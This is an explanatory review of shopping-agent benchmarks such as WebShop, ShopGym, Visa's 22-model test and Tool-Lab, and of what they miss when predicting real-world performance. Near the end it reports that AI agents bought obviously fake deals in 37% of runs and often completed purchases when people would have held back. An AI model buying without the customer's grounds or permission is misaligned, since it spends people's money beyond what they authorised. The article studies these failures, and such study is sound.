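Builders of shopping tests have to choose between live websites and hand-built simulations, according to *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). DeepShop (2025) sends agents to live websites, which are realistic but change from day to day, so two teams can't repeat the same test. WebShop, WebMall and ShoppingBench (2025) are hand-built simulations, which stay the same but cover few kinds of shop. *ShopGym* copies live shops automatically and is meant to be both realistic and repeatable. Most of the researchers work for Shopify, which sells software for running online shops.

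To copy a shop, AI agents first browse the live site and write a specification of its menus, filters, page types and price range, without brand names. Coding agents then build a shop from the specification, and other agents inspect it and report faults until it works. Each copy costs about 60 dollars to make.

To make a direct comparison with real shops, the team built three "twin" shops with the same product data and appearance. GPT-5 then attempted matching tasks in each real shop and its twin, three times each. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs in the real shops and 72.4% in the twins, and took almost the same number of steps (13.1 and 13.3). The results were less similar for individual kinds of task.

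| Task | Real shops | Twins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% | +4.4 |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% | −2.2 |
| Use a filter | 66.7% | 75.8% | +9.1 |
| Complete a journey of several steps | 60.4% | 55.6% | −4.8 |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% | +22.3 |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% | +11.1 |

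Averages can match like this because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If both shops have the same mix of tasks, then

overall difference = Σ (share of tasks of one kind) × (difference on that kind)

If 10% of a test's tasks concern returns and 46% are long journeys, the returns questions raise the twin's average by 0.10 × 22.3, or about 2.2 points, and the journeys lower it by 0.46 × 4.8, also about 2.2 points. The two averages are then about equal, but a shop owner who used the twin to predict how well an agent answers questions about returns would overestimate its score by 22.3 points.

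Savadikar's team thinks that policy questions and filters are easier in the twins because their pages have cleaner code and their policies are shorter. That is plausible, but the gap on returns may come from very few attempts. If each shop had one returns question, three shops and three runs would make nine attempts. The scores of 44.4% and 66.7% match four and six out of nine, so the 22-point difference would be two attempts. Shipping questions moved in the same direction, but there the difference would be a single attempt.

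Individual runs differed more than the averages did. In 26.8% of matched pairs, GPT-5 succeeded in one version of the shop and failed in the other. About 40% of pairs would differ if results in the two shops were unrelated, so the twins help predict which tasks will fail. Some of these differences must arise because GPT-5 would sometimes get different results from two attempts in the same shop.

Many of the failures would not have mattered to a customer. In the real shops, the most common failure, at 40%, was not visiting a page address that the task required. In another 9% of failures, the agent reached the right content by the wrong route. The very low scores for shipping policies may therefore be due more to strict checking than to agents being unable to find out what delivery costs.

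*ShopGym*, by Savadikar and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence so far that a language-model agent's results can carry over from a simulated shop to a real one. That evidence applies to simulators copied from the real shop in question. WebShop resembles a small Amazon from 2022, and no such comparison supports using its scores to predict results in a different shop. The *ShopGym* tasks also end at the basket, so payment and delivery remain untested.

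### Shops that agents cannot enter or read

Real shops often deny agents access, which simulated shops never do. The Information, a technology news site, reported that after OpenAI and Google released agents that browse the web, many sites treated them as bots and blocked them. The agents that got through struggled to shop accurately.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (October 2026) measures the problem by keeping the task fixed and varying the shop. Of 555 merchants' sites, about one in five did not let an agent that identified itself read the home page. If an agent's orders were spread evenly over sites like these 555, and it chose the right product 78% of the time, it could correctly complete at most about 62% of its orders. Even if it always chose the right product, it could complete only about 80%.

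Even when an agent can access a shop, the shop may not publish what the agent needs to know. The study examined four merchants in depth, and every one left either the full price or a refund term unclear after the agent had read its pages. In a larger group assessed by a program, the term merchants most often left unclear was the full price, including all charges. An agent used to WebShop, where only the listed price counts, may take the first price it sees as the final one.

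The study is a pilot and hasn't yet shown that its measurements predict failed purchases or disputes. But it shows that an agent's real success rate depends partly on the shop, and simulator scores don't reflect the shop's effect.

### Visa's test with a customer who leaves things out

In November 2026, the payments company Visa published a test of 22 AI models from 12 developers (Visa, 2026). Each model had three attempts at each of 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a television or a laptop, for 990 runs in total.

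In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the customer was another AI agent. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window or compatibility with a child's games console, and volunteered only some of them. To pass, the shopping agent had to find out all the others by asking and then make the right decision. In some cases that was to buy nothing, which is never the right decision in WebShop.

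| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 57.2% |
| Best models | 82.2% |
| Worst model | 28.9% |
| Scenarios passed on all three attempts | 34.2% |
| Failed runs that ended in a purchase | 54% |

About 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that failed the test (the failure rate multiplied by the last figure). Some of those products may have suited the customer, since an agent that guessed correctly without asking enough questions also failed. Visa wanted to rule out lucky guesses, which would satisfy a customer once but aren't reliable.

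If each attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, an agent would pass all three attempts at a scenario only 19% of the time. The models did so more often, partly because the results combine strong and weak models. But models often failed a scenario they had passed on another attempt, which a single run per scenario would not have shown.

Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of their runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. A model that misses a need fails automatically, which guarantees some of that gap, so the gap isn't separate evidence that asking questions leads to better purchases.

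The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks. Each model had 45 runs, so a score of 82.2% is 37 passes, and the 76% that Roberts gives for the third-place Claude model is 34. The difference is three runs, and the 45 runs cover only 15 different scenarios. A model's score here may also depend a good deal on how the simulated customer replies, since an agent in the ReSpAct experiment with WebShop did far better with a human customer than with a simulated one.

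Visa sells services for purchases made by AI agents and presents the test as a way to build trust in those agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though a 43% failure rate doesn't obviously help sell those services. The test doesn't yet include checkout, payment or placing the order, but Visa says it will add them.

### When looking costs money

A WebShop agent uses steps but pays nothing when it looks at a product. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested what happens when looking has a price, using eight language models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. Nordqvist (2026) describes the experiment in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* and mentions no sponsor.

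The models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. The instruction either asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and each request was either free or cost a simulated 10 dollars. The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per weight.

| Instruction | Free inspection | 10 dollars per inspection |
|---|---|---|
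| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

Under the vague instruction with costly inspection, the models often did not request the weights. A 12-ounce bag at 9 dollars, for example, costs 75 cents an ounce, while a 32-ounce bag at 20 dollars costs 62.5 cents an ounce. An agent that requests the prices but not the weights will wrongly identify the small bag as the better deal.

Whether that was a mistake is debatable. Paying 10 dollars to find out which coffee is a few cents cheaper makes no sense, so a careful shopper with a vague instruction might also stop looking. The experiment shows more clearly that the same models behave very differently depending on what information costs and how the goal is worded. WebShop's scores come from a setting where the request lists what to check and checking is free. In a real shop, checking could cause delays, incur fees for using a model, or run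 into a limit on how many pages the site will serve.

The researchers also split the price into dollars and cents, which no real shop does, so a model had to request each separately. When they repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, models could still leave out the weight.

### False offers and premature purchases

Scams are a harder problem, because the seller has a reason to make a false offer look genuine. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned before Black Friday that AI systems were accidentally steering shoppers towards shops that scammers had created with AI. WebShop has no fake sellers, so an agent that believes every description can still get a perfect score.

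In an experiment reported by Manic (2026) in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it, so the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average if each model made the same number of runs. These rates depend on how the fake looked and what else was for sale, so they don't measure the risk to an ordinary customer. The difference between Opus and the other models is more informative, because a test without fake offers could have given all nine similar scores.

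Agents can also buy too soon when the seller is honest. *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026) examines when an agent should complete a purchase and when it should ask first. A product that suits the customer isn't reason enough to buy, because the decision also depends on whether the agent has good grounds to go ahead, whether the customer can reverse the purchase, how much it costs and how urgent it is. Current models only partly accounted for these factors and often bought when people would have held back.

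Adding a check on the agent's grounds for buying reduced the problem and interrupted the customer much less than asking for confirmation every time. People also differ on when an agent should buy and when it should stop. A few of a person's own judgements about when to buy were a better guide to that person's preference than any choice of prompt or model the study tried. WebShop treats all its requests as coming from one silent customer and counts any full match as a success, so an agent that trains there has no reason to learn when a particular customer would want it to stop.
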